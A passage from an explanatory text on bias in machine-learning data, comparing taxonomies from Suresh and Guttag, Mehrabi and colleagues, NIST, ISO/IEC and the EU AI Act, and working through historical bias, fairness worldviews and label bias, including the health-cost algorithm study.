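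In 2018, Silva and Kenney extended this taxonomy to racial bias in decision-making. Suresh and Guttag object that categories in the extended version, such as "training data bias", contain many distinct problems. They divide that category in their own framework.

### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag order their types by the stages of a machine-learning project, from the state of the world before data collection to the decisions people make with the finished model. Their 2019 paper has six types. The final version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), adds a seventh, learning bias. They call the types sources of harm and recognise two kinds of harm: withholding opportunities or resources from people, and stigmatising or stereotyping them.

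| Source | How it arises | Example from the 2021 paper | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Data describe an unequal world accurately | Numerical representations of words that link "nurse" with women | Data |
| Representation bias | Data contain too little about some part of the population | ImageNet, a set of images of which about 45% come from the United States and 1% from China | Data |
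| Measurement bias | Recorded features or labels are poor substitutes for the intended quantities | Arrests as a measure of crime | Data |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for which the same features mean different things | A general language tool that misreads posts by young people in Chicago | Modelling |
| Learning bias | Modelling choices widen gaps in performance | Smaller models that lose accuracy on rare cases | Modelling |
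| Evaluation bias | Test data or measures of success do not reflect the people the model will serve | Collections of faces with few dark-skinned women | Testing |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for a different problem from the one it addresses | Predictions of future crime that influence the length of sentences | Use |

Measurement bias in this taxonomy covers both labels, such as the hiring engineer's ratings, and features, such as a badly recorded medical history.

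Some invented figures show how aggregation bias works. Suppose that patients with a certain blood reading develop a complication 20% of the time in group A and 40% of the time in group B. A hospital has data on 1,000 such patients from each group and trains a model that ignores group. For this reading the model predicts

(200 + 400) / 2,000 = 30%,

which is wrong for everybody. If the hospital instead has 1,900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, the prediction is

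(380 + 40) / 2,000 = 21%.

The model now suits group A and badly underestimates the risk in group B. Suresh and Guttag mention that a model can be best for no group, or can fit the dominant group when representation bias is also present.

Every row in the hospital's data can be correct, and in the balanced version both groups have plenty of rows. But the model has no way to treat the same reading differently in different groups. If the hospital never recorded group membership, or deleted it, the problem looks much like incomplete data in the 2013 taxonomy. If group membership is available but the model is too simple to use it properly, the problem is in the modelling. Suresh and Guttag warn that methods designed to make predictions independent of group will probably not solve aggregation bias.

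In the Chicago example, Desmond Patton and colleagues studied Twitter posts by young people involved with gangs and hired people from the community to interpret the posts. General tools missed the local meanings of certain emojis and hashtags. Some phrases that looked aggressive were lyrics by a local rapper.

Learning bias covers harm that comes from the training procedure. The 2019 framework had no obvious place for such harm. Suresh and Guttag cite research on differential privacy, a way of training that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in the data. This method also reduces the influence of underrepresented examples, so the model handles them less well. Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, can have a similar effect, because a model with limited capacity keeps what it has learned about the most frequent features. Žliobaitė's concern about maximising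 overall accuracy also fits this category.

Evaluation bias does not by itself make a model worse for anyone. It lets a bad model pass. Suresh and Guttag report that dark-skinned women make up only 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two collections that researchers used to test face analysis. Suppose that a system is wrong about 35% of dark-skinned women and 1% of everyone else. Its error on a collection with the smaller share would be

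0.044 × 35% + 0.956 × 1% ≈ 2.5%.

A developer who looked only at this total would think the system was excellent. Reporting results separately for each group or using a more balanced collection would expose the problem. After Buolamwini and Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial systems performed poorly on dark-skinned women, developers began to test on more balanced data.

With deployment bias, a model may do its own task well and still cause harm. Courts have used tools that predict future crime to help decide how long a sentence should be, which is a different question. People may also trust a score too much, or notice it mainly when it confirms what they already believe. Suresh and Guttag cite Megan Stevenson's study of such tools in Kentucky, which showed that evaluating them in isolation gave an unrealistic idea of their benefits.

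#### Overlap between the sources

In the abstract of their 2019 paper, Suresh and Guttag describe a framework that "partitions" harm into distinct categories. A strict partition would put each case in exactly one category, but they allow overlap in the body of both versions. They write in 2021 that "these categories are not mutually exclusive", and in 2019 that "any one application could suffer from any combination of them".

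The commercial face systems in their examples probably did badly because their training data underrepresented dark-skinned women (representation bias), and the test collections then failed to reveal the problem (evaluation bias). Tools that predict crime appear under measurement bias, because they rely on arrests, and again under deployment bias, because judges use them for sentencing. More balanced training data might have helped the face systems but would not make arrests a good measure of crime. An analyst who stopped at the first category that fitted could miss the second problem.

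Suresh and Guttag suggest where some of these biases are likely to occur. Developers often collect images from the web, which does not represent all groups and places equally, so representation and evaluation bias are common in image recognition. Labels that record human decisions, such as diagnoses or ratings of applicants, may indicate measurement bias. Medicine is prone to aggregation bias because a disease can look different in men and women. Deployment bias is a risk wherever a person acts on a model's output.

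#### The framework as a chain of functions

Both versions also describe a project as a chain of functions, each of which can go wrong:

- s draws a sample from the population.
- r turns the intended features into recorded ones, and t does the same for the labels.
- f is the model, which predicts recorded labels from recorded features.
- k calculates how well the model does on test data.
- h combines the model's prediction with other information to reach a decision.

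In the earlier story about job candidates, t is the step from a person's real suitability to a colleague's rating. Representation bias comes from s, or from choosing an unsuitable population before sampling starts. Measurement bias comes from r and t, aggregation bias and learning bias come from f, and deployment bias comes from h. Evaluation bias can come from k or from the test data, which go through their own sampling and measurement.

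Suresh and Guttag changed their account of what causes historical bias between the two versions. In 2019 they attributed it to r and t, like measurement bias, and concluded that changing s would probably not help with either. In 2021 they placed it in the population itself, before any of the functions apply. They still doubted that collecting more data in the same way would help, but suggested that a developer might counter historical bias by deliberately over- or under-sampling parts of the population. The newer position fits their definition better, because a bias that can exist in perfectly measured data can't be caused by measurement.

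### A catalogue arranged as a loop

Stages are not the only possible order. Suresh and Guttag mention that Ntoutsi and colleagues distinguish problems of data generation, data collection and institutions, while Mehrabi and colleagues group biases by how they interact with the data, the algorithm or the user. The latter scheme comes from *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021), by Ninareh Mehrabi, Fred Morstatter and colleagues. They picture a loop in which users produce data, an algorithm learns from the data, and its output affects what users do next. Their catalogue has 19 main types:

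| Part of the loop | Types |
|---|---|
| Data to algorithm (7) | measurement, omitted variable, representation, aggregation, sampling, longitudinal data fallacy, linking |
| Algorithm to user (5) | algorithmic, user interaction, popularity, emergent, evaluation |
| User to data (7) | historical, population, self-selection, social, behavioural, temporal, content production |

Two of these have subtypes. Aggregation includes Simpson's paradox and the modifiable areal unit problem, in which results depend on how an analyst draws the boundaries of geographical areas. User interaction includes biases from how a website presents and ranks its content.

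The loop makes feedback easier to see than a list of stages does. Suresh and Guttag give an example under measurement bias. If managers monitor workers more closely at one factory than at another, they will record more mistakes there, and the higher count may lead them to monitor that factory even more. An analyst who examined only the finished table would find a real difference in recorded mistakes but no sign of how it arose. With the loop in mind, the analyst would ask whether earlier results had influenced how later data were collected.

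The catalogue is less useful for assigning a case to a single type, because some types overlap. Representation bias and sampling bias are separate entries, but both arise when a sample fails to reflect its population, and Mehrabi and colleagues call the two similar. Sampling bias also overlaps with self-selection bias, which occurs when people decide for themselves whether to take part in a study. Mehrabi and colleagues describe self-selection as a subtype of selection or sampling bias, yet they place it in a different part of the loop. If satisfied customers are more likely to answer a survey, their behaviour counts as self-selection bias and the resulting data as sampling bias. Counting how many of the 19 types a dataset contains would therefore count some faults twice.

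### NIST's three categories

NIST's publication has a still longer list, which Schwartz and colleagues compiled from a literature review, conversations with experts, a workshop and public comments. They think efforts to reduce bias focus too much on datasets and algorithms, so they group biases by whether the cause lies in institutions, computation or human thinking.

Systemic bias comes from institutional practices that favour some groups over others. A majority can produce it without conscious prejudice, by following existing rules. Statistical and computational bias consists of systematic errors, especially those from an unrepresentative sample. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts people use when they judge or decide. Schwartz and colleagues warn that human biases are often implicit, and that awareness alone is not enough to control them.

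| Category | Group | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic | (none) | historical, societal, institutional |
| Statistical and computational | Selection and sampling | representation, population, exclusion, popularity, measurement, detection, evaluation, data generation, temporal, uncertainty, ecological fallacy, Simpson's paradox |
| | Processing and validation | amplification, inherited, error propagation, model selection, survivorship |
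| | Use and interpretation | activity, concept drift, emergent, content production, data dredging, feedback loop, linking |
| Human | Individual | anchoring, confirmation, availability heuristic, Dunning–Kruger effect, implicit, cognitive, behavioural, interpretation, selective adherence, Rashomon effect, streetlight effect, presentation, ranking, human reporting, annotator reporting, user interaction, consumer, automation complacency, loss of situational awareness, mode confusion |
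| | Group | groupthink, funding, deployment, sunk cost fallacy |

That makes 51 types, and Schwartz and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive. Many of the human biases are familiar from psychology and have no special connection with machine learning. Anchoring, for instance, is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears.

The three categories are useful for tracing a problem back to its causes, but they separate causes from their effects on the data. Suppose a company has always promoted people who work late, a manager therefore underrates mothers, and the ratings become labels. The company's custom is systemic, the manager's judgement is human, and the resulting error in the labels is statistical. Repairing the labels requires the statistical description, while the other two may show how to stop the company from producing more bad ratings.

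The placement of some types is also debatable. Survivorship bias arises when the data include only the people or things that lasted, such as companies that did not go bankrupt. This is a selection problem, but the list includes it under processing and validation. Schwartz and colleagues write that systemic bias is also called institutional and historical bias, and then list institutional and historical bias as two of the three types of systemic bias.

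In their discussion of American law, they describe a harm that comparisons between groups can miss. A person with a disability may do badly on an employer's assessment because of the disability and be turned down for the job. Disability law usually treats this as "screening out" an individual rather than as disparate impact, and may require the employer to change the procedure for that person. Equal average results for people with and without disabilities would not show that the assessment was fair to this applicant.

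### The international standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published their catalogue, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027), in 2021, a few months before NIST published its own. The catalogue traces unwanted bias to the people involved, the data or the design of the system. The word "unwanted" matters because some bias is intended, as in the work of Danks and London, since a system needs to favour some outcomes over others to do its job.

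Its table of contents, reproduced in ISO/IEC's public preview, has three lists of sources:

| Family | Sources |
|---|---|
| Human cognitive biases | automation bias, group attribution bias, implicit bias, confirmation bias, in-group bias, out-group homogeneity bias, societal bias, rule-based system design, requirements bias |
| Data bias | statistical bias, data labels and labelling process, non-representative sampling, missing features and labels, data processing, Simpson's paradox, data aggregation, distributed training, other sources |
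| Engineering decisions | feature engineering, algorithm selection, hyperparameter tuning, informativeness, model bias, model interaction |

The three types of Calders and Žliobaitė all have close counterparts under data bias: labels and labelling, non-representative sampling, and missing features. Societal bias appears among the human cognitive biases here, whereas Schwartz and colleagues consider it systemic. Hyperparameters, in the last row, are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as a limit on the model's complexity.

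Simpson's paradox appears in the lists of Mehrabi and colleagues, NIST and ISO/IEC, each time in different company. It occurs when a pattern that holds within every group reverses once an analyst combines the groups. Suppose that a company hires for two departments:

| Department | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Administration | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
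| Both | 52 of 100 (52%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

Women do better than men in each department but much worse overall, because most of them apply to the department that hires fewer people. The records may be complete and correct. NIST's list puts the paradox under selection and sampling, ISO/IEC's under data bias, and Mehrabi and colleagues' under aggregation. Aggregation describes this example best, since the reversal appears only when the analyst combines the departments. The table can't show whether women's concentration in administration is itself unfair.

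TR 24027 mainly describes sources of bias and ways to measure it, with a chapter on treatment. ISO/IEC's later *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (TS 12791, 2024) concentrates on techniques for reducing bias throughout a system's life. Regression means predicting a number, such as a salary, instead of a category. The document's scope is limited to these two kinds of task and does not include systems that generate text or images.

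The European standards organisations soon adopted TS 12791. CEN/CLC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, and its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no linked directive or regulation. The older catalogue of biases, ISO/IEC TR 24027, also remains in use. Singapore Standards' *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026* (2026) is an identical national version.

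### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes a legal duty to examine data for bias. Article 10 covers high-risk systems trained on data, such as programs that select job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system or has it developed, must examine its training, validation and test data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The Act emphasizes cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, the feedback that Mehrabi and colleagues represent as a loop. The provider must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it identifies.

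Article 10 prescribes no taxonomy, so a provider could organise the examination by Suresh and Guttag's seven sources, ISO/IEC's families or its own list. The article does set general quality standards that resemble the three types of 2013. Datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. Errors can include incorrect labels, an unrepresentative dataset comes from biased sampling, and an incomplete one may lack important columns. But a dataset could meet all these standards and still accurately reflect past discrimination, so meeting them doesn't replace the separate examination for bias.

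The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for systems in areas the Act lists, including employment and credit, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

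## Historical bias: accurate records of an unequal world

Suresh and Guttag use the term "historical bias" for the bias in data that accurately reflect past discrimination. Checks for errors or gaps will not find it, because it can exist even when sampling and measurement are perfect. They point out that even a perfect measure of crime might reflect the historical factors that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods. In the 2019 version of their paper, they describe historical bias as "a normative concern with the state of the world", a conflict between the world as it is and the values a model should pass on.

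In the 2021 version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag illustrate historical bias with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that a program learns from large collections of text. They cite a 2018 study by Garg and colleagues, in which embeddings trained on text from a particular decade reflected that decade's biases about women and ethnic minorities. The embeddings may describe the language of the time correctly and still carry its stereotypes into a chatbot or a translation program.

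### Image searches for "CEO"

In 2018, women held 5% of the chief executive posts in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. In 2019, Suresh and Guttag asked whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that number.

Suppose an image search for chief executives returns 100 photographs. If only one shows a woman, women are underrepresented even relative to the Fortune 500, and adding photographs of the missing executives would help. If five show women, the results match the Fortune 500, but a girl who sees them may still conclude that running a company is a man's job. Reinforcing that stereotype is a harm even if no one loses a job or a loan.

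Suresh and Guttag report that Google had recently changed its results for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of women. They want a range of people, including those the results affect, to judge the possible harms, and do not propose a correct percentage themselves. They accept that a decision made this way may conflict with perfectly accurate data.

Their later suggestion of deliberate over-sampling shows how much depends on that judgement. If a developer decides that 30% of the pictures should be of women, each picture of a woman needs a weight w relative to each picture of a man, where

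0.05w / (0.05w + 0.95) = 0.30, so w ≈ 8.1.

The calculation is easy once somebody has chosen 30%, but nothing in the data supports 30% over 20% or 50%.

This case does not fit well in the 2013 taxonomy. Calders and Žliobaitė classify past discrimination as a source of incorrect labels, which fits the example of a university that rejected qualified women. But whether someone runs a company is an objective label in their sense, and it is correct for everyone in the Fortune 500. No rows are missing, and adding another column would not change the 5% figure. Their pay gap example is the closest match, but it assumes that the gap will shrink. Someone who objects to the 5% figure would call the data historically biased even if women's share of these posts never changed.

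### Statistical and societal bias

In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) divide "biased data" into statistical bias and societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or measurement error. Societal bias consists of objectionable social structures that even representative, accurate data record. The paper distinguishes the world as it should and could be, the world as it is, and the world according to the data. Societal bias is the gap between the first two, and statistical bias is the gap between the last two.

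Lending data can contain both statistical and societal bias. Mitchell and colleagues note that immigrant communities have historically made more use of informal loans. A credit record that counts only bank loans therefore understates how much these borrowers have repaid, which is statistical bias. Even if a bank recorded every loan, immigrants might still default more often because employers discriminate against them and pay them less. The record would then have no statistical bias but would still reflect societal bias.

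Societal bias can also cause statistical bias. If racist policing leads to more arrests in one group for the same conduct, then arrests are a faulty measure of crime. Mitchell and colleagues say that a perfect measure of crime would make the data free of bias in a statistical sense but not in a normative one, because crime rates reflect societal bias, including in how society defines crime. They think that addressing societal bias may require collecting data differently, and that in some cases no technical solution may exist.

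Sometimes people want a record to omit true facts. In the United States, credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. The designers of one tool for assessing defendants before trial made it ignore missed court dates once a certain time has passed. Mitchell and colleagues see these rules as moral decisions about how to evaluate a person that have little to do with measurement accuracy.

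### Construct, observed and decision spaces

To separate statistical from societal bias, an analyst needs to know what the world is actually like. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, start from the problem that the qualities of interest are often impossible to observe. They describe a decision as a passage through three spaces, illustrated by college admissions:

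- The construct space contains people as they really are in the qualities that should count, such as perseverance.
- The observed space contains what the college can measure, such as answers to a questionnaire about perseverance.
- The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission or a predicted grade.

Each space has a distance d, which states how far apart two people are. A procedure f is fair, by their definition, if people who are close in the construct space receive similar decisions:

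d_construct(x, y) ≤ ε implies d_decision(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′

Here ε and ε′ are small tolerances. Nobody can check the condition directly, because the construct space is unobservable. The college has to make an assumption about that space, and Friedler and colleagues describe two, which they call worldviews.

The first is "what you see is what you get". It holds that measurement barely changes the distances between people. If g is the process of measurement, then for every pair of people

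|d_construct(x, y) − d_observed(g(x), g(y))| ≤ ε.

The second is "we're all equal", which holds that groups have almost the same distribution in the construct space:

W(group 1, group 2) < ε

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's.

The two worldviews are compatible if the groups look alike in the data. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the worldviews contradict each other when the data contain a clear gap between groups. Both can also be false, since a faulty measurement may exaggerate a real difference.

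Friedler and colleagues define structural bias as measurement that distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. They consider it present when the ratio of between-group to within-group distortion exceeds a chosen threshold. As an example, they cite research that found that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, functioned differently for African-American students.

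Each worldview supports a different kind of procedure. If what the college sees is what it gets, it should treat applicants with similar measurements similarly. Friedler and colleagues prove that this guarantees fairness, provided that decisions can vary by degrees. A yes-or-no decision needs a cutoff, which always separates some nearly identical applicants. If all groups are equal, the college should instead give the groups similar outcomes, as demographic parity requires. The proof is short, because a process that starts with groups close together in the construct space and leaves them close together in the decision space hasn't moved them far apart.

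### One dataset under two worldviews

Whether a dataset counts as biased depends on the worldview. Suppose that 1,000 applicants from well-funded schools (group A) and 1,000 from poorly funded schools (group B) take a college-readiness test. The test labels 300 applicants in group A and 150 in group B as ready.

| Worldview | Truly ready in A | Truly ready in B | Wrong labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
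| What you see is what you get | 300 | 150 | 0 | Unbiased |
| We're all equal | 300 | 300 | 150 | Biased against B |

The second row is based on the assumption that the test is right about group A and about those it passes in group B. Suppose the college has 450 places and admits everyone whom the test labels as ready. This result is acceptable under the first worldview, but under the second, the college has turned away half of the ready applicants in group B. If the college instead admits 225 from each group, the equal rates are acceptable under the second worldview. Under the first, the college has turned away 75 ready applicants from group A and admitted 75 from group B who aren't ready.

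The same problem arises with records of crime. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) considers two groups that reoffend equally often, but the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, so the recorded rates differ. Analysts usually can't measure the true rates, so they have to assume either that the rates are equal or that the records reflect them.

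In Friedler and colleagues' second reading of "We're all equal," the groups may really differ, but the college should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances beyond the applicants' control, such as the quality of their schools. The test may correctly show that only 150 applicants in group B are ready today, but the college compares that number with how many would have been ready had they attended better schools, perhaps 300. On this reading, the data are historically biased even though the labels contain no measurement errors.

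Friedler and colleagues treat both readings as one axiom because the mathematics is the same, but the readings lead to different actions for the college. If the test overlooks 150 ready applicants, a better test could find them. If those applicants are not ready yet, improving the test won't help, and the college would have to teach them the material their schools didn't cover.

To help tell the readings apart, the college could admit a random sample of the 850 applicants in group B whom the test rejected. If the test has missed 150 ready people, about 18% of the sample should cope with the courses from the start. If the test is accurate, almost none should. A result near zero would count against the factual claim that the groups are equally ready, but it wouldn't settle the choice between "what you see is what you get" and the second reading of "we're all equal", because these views differ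 over what admission should reward rather than who is ready now. Friedler and colleagues list three things it could reward: achievement at the time of application, potential at birth, or the ability that applicants would have if their class backgrounds were equal.

Inequality between groups may not be unjust, even when it arose during people's lives. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) adds a space before the construct space to represent people's potential before life has affected it, and separates just from unjust influences between the two. For instance, if some of the students in group B had freely chosen to prepare for a trade instead of college, their lower readiness for college might not be unjust. A gap in accurate data is therefore not enough to establish historical bias.

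(The name "We're All Equal" can mislead, because Favier and colleagues use it for another assumption, that the label is independent of the protected attribute among people with the same features. Groups may then have different success rates if their features differ.)

### Whether historical bias belongs to the data

If the college's test is accurate, it seems odd to blame the data for the state of the schools. The argument that historical bias is not a property of data at all has three premises:

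1. Data are biased only if they differ systematically from what they should represent.
2. Data should represent the world as it is.
3. Historical bias can exist when the data match the world as it is.

Historical bias can therefore exist even when the data are unbiased, so it must lie in society or in how people use accurate predictions.

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) concludes that a prediction model should capture objectionable societal bias accurately, and that the rule that distributes benefits should correct it. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, similarly separates the fairness of a procedure from questions of distributive justice. If the college wants to offer free preparatory courses, for example, it needs to know who isn't ready. An analyst who made the groups equal by relabelling 150 unready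 students in group B as ready would deprive those students of the courses.

This division of labour works best when a separate decision follows the prediction, as it can in image search. In its account of the three spaces, *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) treats the position each item receives as the decision. A search engine could therefore estimate relevance from unaltered data and then apply a rule about the order of the results. Word embeddings are harder to handle this way because developers build them into many different programs, and no single rule at the end can correct them all.

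The main reply to the argument rejects the second premise. People choose what data should represent, and the other types of bias depend on such a choice too. The driving data from Pittsburgh are biased only if they are meant to represent the whole country, and a recruiter's unfair rejection is a wrong label only if the label is meant to record merit. If historical bias does not count as bias because it requires a reference distribution, then sampling bias and label bias do not count either. The reference distribution also does not have to make all groups equal. In the framework of *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024), fairness depends on the probabilities in an assumed fair world, where groups may have different distributions.

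A defender of the argument can answer that some references are matters of fact. A census can establish how many people live in the countryside, but no survey can establish how many women ought to run large companies. The difference is real, but it doesn't neatly separate historical bias from the other types, because merit and readiness for college are also partly matters of definition. The reply seems stronger on definition and the original argument stronger on remedies, since accurate records are often needed to correct an injustice. Anyone who calls the Fortune 500 data biased still has to explain, on grounds outside the data, why 5% is too low.

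## Label bias: wrong decisions, stand-in outcomes and annotator error

Label bias occurs when recorded outcomes are wrong, or stand in badly for the intended outcome, in a way that depends on group. Historical bias, by contrast, can exist in a dataset whose labels are all correct. Many taxonomies treat label bias as a single type, but it can arise in three ways. A past decision-maker may have discriminated, the data may record a different outcome from the one of interest, or the people or programs that assigned the labels may have made more mistakes about one group.

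### Intended and recorded labels

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the outcome that matters to the people making a decision and Y for the outcome in their data. In hiring, Y* might be job performance and Y a manager's review. Label bias occurs when the relationship between Y and Y* differs between groups. In the formulas below, A is the group of the person the label describes, not the group of whoever assigned it, and A = 0 is the disadvantaged group.

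With a discriminatory decision, Y is a choice that somebody made about a person and Y* is the choice that the person merited. Some people who merited the favourable outcome didn't receive it, and this happened more often in one group because of prejudice:

P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, A = 0) > P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1, A = 1)

At the company whose raters marked down 20 of the 60 deserving women, the left side is 1/3 and the right side is 0. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models such a decision-maker as flipping a fixed share of one group's favourable labels.

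A stand-in label is an accurate record of some other quantity, V. Every entry satisfies Y = V, but among people with the same Y*, the average of V depends on group:

E[V | Y* = y, A = 0] ≠ E[V | Y* = y, A = 1] for some y

Arrests used as a measure of crime fit this definition when the police watch one group more closely than others, even if the arrest records contain no mistakes.

Annotator error occurs when somebody tries to report a fact, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and errs more often for one group:

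P(Y ≠ Y* | Y* = y, A = 0) ≠ P(Y ≠ Y* | Y* = y, A = 1) for some y

The formula treats each value of Y* separately because total error rates can hide a difference between groups. A radiologist who misses tumours in women and reports nonexistent ones in men could have the same total error rate for both.

Discriminatory decisions also satisfy this last condition mathematically, but Y* means something different in the two cases. A biopsy can show whether there was a tumour, but establishing which applicants deserved a job requires first deciding what counts as merit.

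One label can combine several of these faults. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) separates a "construct gap" from "human labeling bias" but says that they often occur together. For example, promotions are a stand-in for skill, and the managers who decide them may be biased. Even if every manager were fair, promotions would still not be the same as skill.

Label errors do less damage when they are equally common in all groups. Suresh and Guttag (2019) write that a model trained on enough data will overcome purely random errors. This is true of yes-or-no predictions but not always of probabilities. If annotators flip 10% of all labels at random, a true probability p becomes 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.8p + 0.1. A probability above one half stays above it, but 90% becomes 82%.

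### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems use algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, these algorithms assess about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used. They had its inputs, its predictions and the label it was predicting, which is unusual for a commercial product.

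The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The hospital used the score as a measure of need, but the algorithm's label was the patient's total medical cost in the coming year.

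Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same outcomes on average:

| Outcome at similar risk scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Annual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

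The two results fit together because the hospital's Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less to treat than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had lower costs for specialists and surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as poor transport, inflexible jobs, discrimination by doctors and mistrust of the health system. Comparing average costs alone would have hidden the problem, because Black patients were sicker (1.90 active illnesses against 1.20) and therefore cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540).

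To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

| Training label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients among the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
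| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although the new model was worse at finding expensive patients.

The paper's abstract gives a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation, not from a new label. The simulation replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. It used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, information that no model has in advance, so 46.5% is not a realistic forecast of what relabelling would achieve.

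The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Using the same features and training process with a new label that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases are fixable. But the hospital already had medical records from which to build a better label, and a company may have only its raters' opinions.

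### Objective labels that mislead

Calders and Žliobaitė claimed in 2013 that biased past decisions can make only subjective labels incorrect. Health-care cost is objective by their definition, because two accountants who add up the same bills should get the same total. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost "well measured", but it was a misleading label for health need.

The claim is true in a narrow sense, since each total is a correct record of spending. But an analyst who used it to rule out label bias would have missed the fault in this algorithm. Prejudice can also affect objective records. A patient's annual cost depends on many decisions about tests, referrals and treatment. If a doctor takes a Black patient's pain less seriously and orders fewer tests, the bill will be lower but still correct. Analysts therefore also need to check whether an objective label has the same relationship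 to the intended outcome in every group.

Whether a cost column contains label bias depends on its purpose. An insurer setting next year's budget is interested in cost itself, so the column would contain no label bias for that task. Obermeyer and colleagues consider the manufacturer's choice of cost reasonable, because care-management programmes aim partly to save money.

Taxonomies give this fault different names. Suresh and Guttag don't discuss the health-cost study, but it fits their category of measurement bias, which also includes annotators' prejudices. Favier and colleagues call the same case label bias, but their formal model doesn't fully cover it. The model flips a yes-or-no label with a probability that depends only on group and the true label. Cost is an amount, and the cost gap between Black and White patients depends partly on which illnesses they have. The gap fell from $1,801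 to $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues controlled for the specific illnesses as well as their number. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses both terms in one discussion of arrests, missed diagnoses and partly automated labels. "Label bias" is the more precise name here, because "measurement bias" can refer to a fault in either a label or a feature.

### Labels as measurements

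Health need is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly, and so belongs to what Friedler and colleagues call the construct space. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms from algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the quantity that represents it. A developer who uses cost as the label for need has adopted the measurement model need = cost, perhaps without noticing.

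They explain measurement error with the example of height. If h is a person's true height, a single measurement is

ĥ = h + ε,

where ε is the error. With a good ruler, the errors average out to zero over many measurements. But on dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would leave this error in place.

Jacobs and Wallach propose two broad tests. Reliability asks whether repeated measurements of an unchanged construct agree. They cite a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next in a system based on pupils' test results. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Validity asks whether the measurements are meaningful and useful, and has seven aspects:

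| Aspect of validity | Question about the measurements |
|---|---|
| Face | Do they look plausible? |
| Content | Do they capture the whole construct and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Do they agree with established measures of the same construct? |
| Discriminant | Do they also pick up a different construct? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that did not go into them? |
| Hypothesis | Do they support known hypotheses about the construct? |
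| Consequential | What happens when people use them? |

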